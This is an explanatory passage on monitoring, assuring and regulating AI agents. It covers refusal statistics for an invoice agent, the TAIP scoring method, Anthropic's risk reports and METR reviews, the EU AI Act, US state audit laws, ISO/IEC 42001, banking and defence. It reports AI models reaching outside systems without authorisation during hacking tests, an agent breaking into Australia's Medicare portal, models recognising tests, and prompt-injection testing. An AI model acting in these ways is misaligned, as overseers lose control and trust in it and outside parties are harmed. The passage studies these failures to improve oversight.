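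A leading indicator, such as the number of refusals, is harder to interpret. Refusals can rise because the agent has become worse, because someone is attacking it, or because the company has more invoices. They can also fall to zero because the software has stopped checking. If refusals average two a day, three days in a row without any would happen by chance only about 0.25% of the time, so the company should also investigate unusually quiet periods.

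The threshold determines how many false alarms staff have to deal with. The table assumes that refusals normally occur independently at an average of two a day.

| Investigate at | False alarms a year | Average wait for an alarm if the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 5 refusals in a day | 13 | 3 working days |
| 6 | 4 | 5 working days |
| 7 | 1 | 9 working days |

Staff could manage thirteen false alarms a year. But if the company watched 40 indicators with the same false-alarm rate, staff would face about two every working day and might stop investigating them properly. The company should reserve the sensitive thresholds for indicators linked to large losses.

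### Four wrongful payments in 90,000 invoices

At full authority, the agent has handled 90,000 invoices in a little over four months, and staff have found four wrongful payments, or 4.4 per 100,000. That seems comfortably within the company's limit of 10 per 100,000. At the limit, wrongful payments would cost an average of £10,500 a month even if each were for £5,000.

With only four wrongful payments, though, the observed rate may be lower than the true rate by chance. If wrongful payments occur independently at a constant rate, a true average of 10.24 per 90,000 invoices would give a 2.5% chance of four or fewer, and a true average of 1.09 would give a 2.5% chance of four or more. These two averages form a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 invoices. The limit of 10 lies inside this interval, so the company has not yet shown that the agent meets it.

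If the agent makes no more wrongful payments, it will take about 12,400 more invoices, or 13 working days, to bring the upper end of the interval down to 10. A fifth wrongful payment would raise the total needed to about 117,000 invoices.

The company should also choose its statistical standard before it looks at the results, because a manager who could choose afterwards would be tempted to pick whichever standard the agent passed. The interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, whereas the 95% upper bound for clean test results allows the full 5% at the upper end. With the upper bound, the upper figure is 10.2 and two more clean days would be enough.

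In the meantime, the finance director can reasonably let the agent continue, because the best estimate is less than half the limit and the accounting software caps each loss. She shouldn't raise the payment limit on this evidence.

### What a new model does to the estimate

Now the supplier replaces the model. The new one handles 3,000 past invoices without a wrongful payment, and the company has to decide how much of the old model's record to count.

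| Share of the old record counted | Wrongful payments | Invoices | 95% interval per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 93,000 | 1.2 to 11.0 |
| A quarter | 1 | 25,500 | 0.1 to 21.8 |
| None | 0 | 3,000 | 0 to 123 |

The same 3,000 tests can support an upper limit of 11 or 123, depending on how much of the old model's record the company counts. To help decide, the company can give both models the same past invoices and read every case in which they disagree. If they disagree on only five, and the new model is right each time, counting some of the old record is defensible. The company would still be guessing about cases that neither test set contains, such as a new kind of fraud.

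A safer plan is to keep using the old model while running the new one in parallel. After 37 clean working days, the new model's own record would bring the upper end of the interval below 10. If the supplier withdraws the old model before then, the agent should go back to the £700 limit.

### Failures that no indicator shows

The four wrongful payments are only the ones that somebody found. Suppliers will complain if they are underpaid but may keep quiet if they are overpaid. If staff find half of all wrongful payments, the interval becomes roughly 2.4 to 22.8 per 100,000. To estimate the share that staff find, the company can plant errors, as it does to test its clerks.

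AI companies have the same difficulty with their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems, which Anthropic disclosed in July. In August, staff preparing records for METR noticed a set of relevant transcripts that the company's search had missed. They found a fourth incident in that set, which had occurred in January.

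Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. The larger search is much more reassuring, but finding four known cases is a limited test of whether it would find an unfamiliar one. Planting disguised examples would be a harder test.

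Staff can also learn to improve an indicator without improving the agent. Suppose the finance manager's bonus depends on reducing refused payments. Refusals would fall if engineers fixed the agent's mistakes, but also if they told it to send every doubtful invoice to a clerk or loosened the rule that refuses payments. The company can make these workarounds harder by also tracking referrals to clerks. Any change to a threshold should need the finance director's approval.

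### What TAIP automates

Much of this monitoring is repetitive, so software could do it. In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) argue that auditors' occasional reports can't keep up with fast, short-lived agents. The paper proposes a score that software recalculates on a schedule or after a chosen event.

First, managers state a claim and divide it into objectives and risks. They give each risk at least one test that returns success or failure, and set the weights and pass marks. The software then collects the results, calculates a weighted average for each risk and compares it with the pass mark. It repeats this at each level until it reaches the original claim, where it compares the total with the board's limits and reports red, amber or green.

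Lupo and colleagues demonstrate the method on a fictional firm with 2,000 staff that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot and an agent called PolicyHelper. The claim is that both protect data and resist attacks.

| Part of the claim | Weight | Score | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection, four tests | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Pass |
| Resistance to manipulation and abuse, three tests | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.80 | Fail |
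| Whole system | | 0.818 | 0.80 | "Green with Exceptions" |

In one of the seven tests, an automated tool injected prompts successfully in 3 of 10 attempts. The system was still rated green because good data protection scores raised the average. If all four data tests had scored 1, the total would have reached the pass mark even if 84% of injection attempts had succeeded. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

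Lupo and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can hide local failures. They guard against this by checking each part separately, so a failed part creates an exception and a duty to repair it. That works if managers read the exceptions. For the invoice agent, it would be safer to mark the whole result red whenever a payment gets past a gate, regardless of the average.

The example shows that the arithmetic can combine different kinds of evidence, but not that TAIP would detect a real agent getting worse. A working reference version remains future work. Lupo and colleagues also compared TAIP with 13 existing frameworks on a scale they designed themselves, and rated only TAIP as ready for continuous assurance. They accept that this could favour TAIP.

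TAIP also relies on the tests and logs it receives, because checking their integrity is outside its scope. The score stays green even if a broken monitor reports success every day. People still have to choose the claims, weights and pass marks, and decide whether an exception is acceptable. The invoice company could usefully automate the nightly test invoices, the refusal count and the comparison of live permissions with approved ones.

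### How Anthropic revises its risk reports

Developers of the most capable models have to revise their assessments as new models and incidents appear. Anthropic does this through periodic reports. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published its first full *Risk Report* in February 2026, and SiliconANGLE reports that new editions appear every three to six months.

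A new model can prompt an assessment between scheduled assessments. In April, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later it clarified that its red team had tested one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. Anthropic included a list of corrections, so readers could see what had changed.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is organised much like an assurance case. For misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, the report sets out eight claims and lists ways they could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

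In that report, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It cited the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests but said its arguments probably still supported "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The change therefore mostly reflects uncertainty about those arguments.

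New evidence had a clearer effect on the rating for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to and rate its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody would have seen an unusual number of blocked requests.

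Anthropic used another model to search the old conversations, and that model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red teaming. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 others and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still corrected its February rating from "very low" to "low". That was reasonable, because the original rating had assumed protection that part of the system lacked, and a lack of known misuse doesn't make that assumption true. Anthropic also concluded that it was more likely to have similar gaps it didn't know about.

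The invoice company could have the same kind of gap if engineers used a test setting that skipped both the payment checks and the log, and its indicators would still look normal. A reviewer should list every such setting and submit a forbidden payment with each one turned on.

### What outside reviewers changed

METR has reviewed several of these reports. In March, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and expected Anthropic to update the public version to resemble the later one. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the February report didn't adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. The risk could still be low, but finding weak arguments is much of the value of an outside review.

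The reviewers' access has varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

METR had much more access when it reviewed the August section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This matters because a threshold can trigger extra precautions only if someone recognises that a model has crossed it.

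Anthropic had also updated that threshold and the one for novel weapons since February. The Next Web reports that the weapons threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" a threat actor and now covers those that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models may give significant help but don't meet the new test. The new wording may describe the danger more precisely, but it makes the two reports harder to compare. Publishing a rating under both the old and new thresholds for one cycle would show readers whether the models or the definition had changed.

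Outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details could help other developers speed up and so increase the risk. He also promises a report on how fast AI is progressing inside Anthropic and where the company stands against its own safety policy.

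## What do laws, standards and sector regulators require?

Companies do much of this work voluntarily. No AI law requires the invoice company to run a stop drill, and none required Anthropic to show METR its internal risk report. When a supplier says its agent is "compliant", a buyer should therefore ask what would happen if it weren't. A regulator can fine a company that breaks a binding law. A company that stops meeting a voluntary standard may lose its certificate, and perhaps a contract that depended on it. Guidance usually carries no penalty of its own, though a regulator may ask why a company ignored it.

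### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law. It places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, but those duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now take effect on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices.

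Paying suppliers isn't on the list, so the invoice agent would escape these duties. But suppose the company builds a similar agent to shortlist job applicants for its Dublin office. This hiring agent would be high-risk. The company would be its provider, the party that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, and would have these duties:

| Duty | What the provider must do | Example for the hiring agent |
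|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, and test it against thresholds set in advance | Decide before testing how far rejection rates may differ between equally qualified men and women |
| Logging | Make the system record events automatically, and keep the logs for at least six months | Record which application the agent read and how it ranked it |
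| Human oversight | Let people understand the system's limits, override it and stop it | Show recruiters the rejected applications as well as the shortlist |
| Robustness and cybersecurity | Make the system resist errors, faults and attacks | Test whether hidden text in a CV can raise its rank |
| Conformity assessment | Establish that the system meets the Act's requirements before anyone uses it | Complete the assessment before the first vacancy |
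| Post-market monitoring | Collect and analyse data on live performance under a written plan, and report serious incidents | Check each month whether recruiters reverse more of the agent's decisions |

Risk management and monitoring continue for as long as the system is in use. The amendment didn't formally postpone the articles on conformity assessment and monitoring, but they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't take effect until December 2027. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027, which leaves providers three months to use it before the classification rules take effect.

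The Act also helps a provider get information from its suppliers. A firm that supplies a model or tool for a high-risk system must agree in writing what documents, technical access and help it will give. The 2026 amendment allows regulators to fine firms that break this rule. The makers of free and open-source tools are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model. But when a company turns another firm's finished AI product into a high-risk system, the original firm can withhold its documents if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

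### When self-assessment is enough

Most providers of listed systems will carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, this applies to every category on the list except biometrics, so a hiring agent does not need outside review before it is used on applicants. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's rules, examines its technical documents against the requirements, and checks that its development process and monitoring match those documents.

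| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Invoice agent | Nobody, because it isn't high-risk |
| Hiring agent and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Listed biometric uses, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise, a notified body |
| AI safety component in a regulated product | The party that the product's own law names. Where that law lets a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by following standards, it must also follow standards or specifications that cover all the AI requirements |

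A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out assessments. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it examines the provider's quality management system and technical documents, then keeps the provider under surveillance. It can also demand further tests or run its own. A public market surveillance authority does this work instead for biometric systems that police or immigration authorities will use.

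The 2026 amendment introduced codes that specify which technologies each notified body is competent to assess. One code covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". It determines who may assess an agent but doesn't specify any test the agent must pass.

VDE, a German technical association, explains that a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment unless the provider planned and documented the change in advance. This rule resembles a reassessment trigger. The company could document that it will update the hiring agent's model every six months and name the tests that each new model must pass. It couldn't do that if its supplier replaced the model without notice. If the company assesses itself, it is also the first to judge whether a change is substantial.

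The rules are more lenient for older systems. If the company puts the hiring agent into service in November 2027, the high-risk duties won't apply until it significantly changes the agent's design. Agents change often, so this exemption may not last long, but it gives companies a reason to describe their changes as minor. Public authorities must make the systems they use comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

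### What the EU can enforce now

As of December 2026, regulators can act against prohibited uses of AI and against developers of general-purpose models, including the models that agents run on. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and report serious incidents. Regulators can't yet fine anyone for a high-risk system's poor logs or weak oversight.

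The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for these models. The amendment also puts it in charge of many systems made by the developer of the underlying model, so it would supervise an agent that OpenAI built on its own model, while an Irish authority would supervise the hiring agent. The AI Office can enter business premises, copy records, order a company to give it access to a system, and appoint independent auditors to help.

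Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the lower figure applies. A company that refuses an inspection by the AI Office can also face a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For a company with a turnover of €365 million a year, that is up to €50,000 a day.

### Illinois, New York and California

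American states have concentrated on the companies that develop the most capable models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its full duties, including the audit, apply if the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Act does not cover the invoice company, even if the company's agent runs on such a model.

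Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of these developers. New York's RAISE Act and California's earlier frontier law, SB 53, rely on disclosure instead. California has since passed two laws about auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405.

| Law | Who is covered | What must be reviewed | By whom and how often | Status in December 2026 |
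|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure | An independent third party, every year from 2028 | Signed, with effect from 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | The developer's safety framework | The developer, every year | Signed, with its main duties applying from 1 January 2027 |
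| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | The developer's safety framework | The developer, every year | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | AI auditors that want state designation | Their expertise, methods and independence | A state agency, which must set criteria by 1 January 2028. Designated auditors then report every year | Signed, with effect from 1 January 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Their independence, transparency and integrity | The same agency, through a registry | Signed |

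Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law requires the auditor to be technically competent and forbids either the auditor or the developer from having a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment terms can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, though it can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes.

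The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, with any permitted redactions.

The text doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a consultancy could audit an AI company with which it runs a joint business group, as Accenture does with Anthropic. It also doesn't require the auditor to test a model. An auditor might find that a developer followed its framework, but the developer wrote that framework and chose its risk thresholds, so a company with a lax threshold could pass more easily than one that once missed a strict threshold.

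The Act protects safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to the auditor, so an employee who tells the auditor about a hidden test result would have to rely on other laws for protection. After OpenAI's dismissals in October, staff may be reluctant to take that risk.

Only the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties for breaking these rules. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit with internal records and interviews could cost more than the first fine. A developer might therefore save money by skipping the audit. The first fine alone may not discourage this, but the later penalties and the publicity probably would.

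### California's rules for auditors

California designates auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire them. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, under which nobody has to undergo an audit to develop or use AI in the state. The California State Senate press release on the signing calls the law a voluntary framework. By 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide what an "independent verification organization" has to prove about its methods, staff and independence. It must also set procedures for withdrawing a designation, for example after a conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity.

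The California and Illinois laws could complement each other. Illinois requires audits but doesn't license auditors, so an Illinois developer could choose a firm that California has vetted. However, California's criteria don't have to be ready until the day the first Illinois audits fall due.

Under an earlier version of SB 813, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to a summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't settle it. This is safer for victims, because a certificate based on weak tests can't shift the burden of proof to them, but it also gives developers less reason to seek an audit.

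Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. CIO Dive reports that the law creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, a law firm's summary, says the same agency is responsible for this task. An auditor's entry in the registry does not mean that the systems the auditor has examined are approved.

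### The White House accord

Six companies have accepted the idea of an external auditor without a law requiring one. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports on the agreement, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump calls it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court.

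The accord probably can't replace an Illinois audit either. Illinois lets a developer comply only through a federal law, regulation or guidance document that requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to its own. The accord is voluntary, so a company can leave whenever it likes. It could still be useful if the auditors publish what they find, because customers and investors could then compare the six companies.

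### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Buyers of agents are more likely to see a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard published in 2023. The certificate covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to control its work with AI. The organisation has to assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year.

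Suppose the invoice company applies for a certificate. The auditor asks how the company approves changes, picks one change to examine, the move to version 12 of the agent, and finds the risk assessment and the finance director's signature. This is good evidence that the procedure exists and that people followed it. The auditor doesn't have to test the agent with hostile emails. If the agent pays a fraudster the next day, the company can keep its certificate as long as it investigates and corrects the fault.

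The certificate is still useful, because an organisation with a working management system knows who owns each risk and what it has promised to fix. The Nimrod safety case team needed that discipline. But a buyer can't learn from a certificate how often the agent pays the wrong account. The organisation also chooses the certificate's scope, so a supplier may hold one that covers its chatbot team but not the team that built the agent.

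ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds to the general rules for management system certifiers, which already require impartiality. Certifiers must have auditors who understand AI and allow enough time for the size and complexity of the client's AI work. In many countries, a national accreditation body checks certifiers against such standards; in Britain, this is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service. A buyer can ask whether a certifier is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, because unaccredited firms can also issue certificates.

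A company can't use the certificate as proof that it meets the EU AI Act. Only harmonised standards listed in the EU's Official Journal give a provider the legal presumption that it complies with the requirements they cover.

### Guidance written for agents

NIST is planning guidance that would address agents more directly. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls adapted from a general baseline, in this case SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. US federal agencies must use the catalogue, and companies may adopt it. It already includes least privilege, and an overlay for agents could, for example, require software to check an agent's permission at every tool call.

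NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned overlays, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. Both are still proposals. The overlay for predictive AI is the furthest along, but NIST has published only an annotated outline of it. On 20 October 2026, NIST replaced "Securing AI" in the project's name with "Super Intelligence", following an executive order that tells federal agencies to use the new term. The renaming didn't change NIST's earlier publications.

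Even a finished overlay would cover only part of a review, because the project aims to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. This aim includes stopping a thief from using the agent's credential, but not necessarily stopping the agent from accepting an improper handling fee on a genuine invoice.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (Infocomm Media Development Authority, 2026) advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and autonomy before deployment, name the people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and teach users what it can do. It recommends human approval at important points and warns that people may come to trust an agent too readily. The framework could help the invoice company plan its controls, but it is voluntary and does not require anyone to check compliance.

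| Instrument | Who can use it | What it reviews | By whom and how often | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | The management system | A certifier, every year in a three-year cycle | Published, voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers | Their competence and procedures | An accreditation body, at intervals | Published, voluntary unless an accreditor requires it |
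| NIST agent overlays | Organisations that secure agents | Security controls | Not settled | Proposed |
| Singapore's framework | Organisations that deploy agents | Limits, accountability, tests and monitoring | The organisation, before and during use | Published, voluntary |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Internal controls | An external auditor | Signed, with no legal force |

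### Banking

Banks have reviewed models for far longer than AI companies have, because a faulty credit or pricing model can lose a lot of money before anyone notices. The Bank of England's *Model risk management principles for banks*, in force since May 2024, applies to larger banks that use their own models to calculate capital. The Bank of England expects them to keep an inventory of all their models, rank them by importance, and have people independent of the developers validate them. Validators examine a model's assumptions and data, compare its predictions with what later happened, and repeat the review at intervals that depend on the model's importance.

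American regulators set out similar ideas in guidance issued in 2011. They replaced it in April 2026 with a version that excludes generative and agentic AI. A US bank that uses an agent must still operate safely and obey anti-money-laundering law, but the new guidance doesn't cover how to validate the agent.

Some suppliers apply the older method voluntarily. In October 2026, The Paypers, a payments news service, reported that the accounting firm Kaufman Rossin had validated compliance agents from Bretton AI. The agents help banks check new customers, investigate possible money laundering, and screen people against sanctions lists. Kaufman Rossin examined the agents' accuracy and stability, whether a reviewer could trace their decisions, and how Bretton manages changes and monitors performance. The agents combine a language model with fixed rules, and a person must review each case before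 the final decision.

The validation covers much of what a reviewer would want to examine, including the agents themselves and not only the company's procedures. But the announcement gives no error rates or sample sizes, so a bank can't tell from it how many sanctioned customers the agents would miss. Bretton also tests its agents against each client's policies, and a bank with unusual customers could get different results. The bank should ask for the full report and test the agents on its own past cases.

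Mandatory human review also needs testing. Suppose an agent recommends closing 500 alerts a day as harmless, and one of them is a real sanctions match. An employee who agrees with every recommendation will be right 99.8% of the time but miss the real match. Planting matches among the alerts would reveal this, as planted errors do for the invoice clerk.

### Defence

Weapons testers have much less live data, and an enemy will try to make the system fail. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in 2023, is binding within the department. It requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot.

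Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt. The weapon must complete its task within the time and area that its operators intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. After a software change, testers check that the safety features still work. Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before use in the field. Some systems, such as supervised defences against incoming missiles, are exempt from these reviews, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive them when there is an urgent military need.

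How well these rules work depends on the people who oversee the testing. In May 2025, the defence secretary cut the office that independently oversees operational testing to 46 staff, about half its previous size. The department still had to test autonomous weapons, but fewer people could check whether the tests were realistic.

The British Ministry of Defence's internal rules, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), cover AI across the armed forces, not only in weapons. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires many countries to decide whether a new weapon would be lawful, but it doesn't specify how to test one.

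| | Banking | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Validators independent of the developers | Test specialists, then senior officials |
| When | Before use, then at intervals that depend on importance | Before development, before use in the field and after changes |
| Main evidence | Comparison with real outcomes | Simulations and field trials |
| Who can stop the system | The bank's managers or its supervisor | Commanders, or officials who refuse approval |
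| Typical weakness | Agents may fall outside the guidance | Outsiders rarely see the results |

The invoice company could compare predictions with outcomes, as banks do, to find payments that looked correct at the time but were wrong. It could also adapt the directive's limits on time and area by having the agent's authority to pay expire each evening and cover only a named group of suppliers.

### Where a compliant system can still be unsafe

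Regulators find it easiest to enforce duties such as keeping a log or hiring an auditor, because an inspector can see when a developer hasn't done so. She can't easily tell whether a risk assessment was good enough, and she may not examine it until somebody has suffered a loss.

The law may also define harm too narrowly to cover an incident. From January 2027, Illinois will require developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Property damage must exceed $1 billion. Deception by a model counts only if the model used it to subvert its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal would probably have met none of these conditions. Even if it had, the Act would have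 required OpenAI to notify Illinois but not Australia.

A risk can also go unchecked when every company involved complies. Suppose the developer of the invoice agent's model passes its Illinois audit, the accounting supplier holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and the invoice company has correctly concluded that the agent isn't high-risk under EU law. None of these three reviews had to look for an old payment script with a working key, which could still empty the company's account.

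The company can close part of this gap through its contracts. It can require the model supplier to give 30 days' notice before replacing a model, and the accounting supplier to release its logs and take part in stop drills. These terms would protect the company only if its managers enforce them, for example by checking that the next model change comes with notice. If a supplier refuses the terms, the company can lower the agent's payment limit or choose another supplier.
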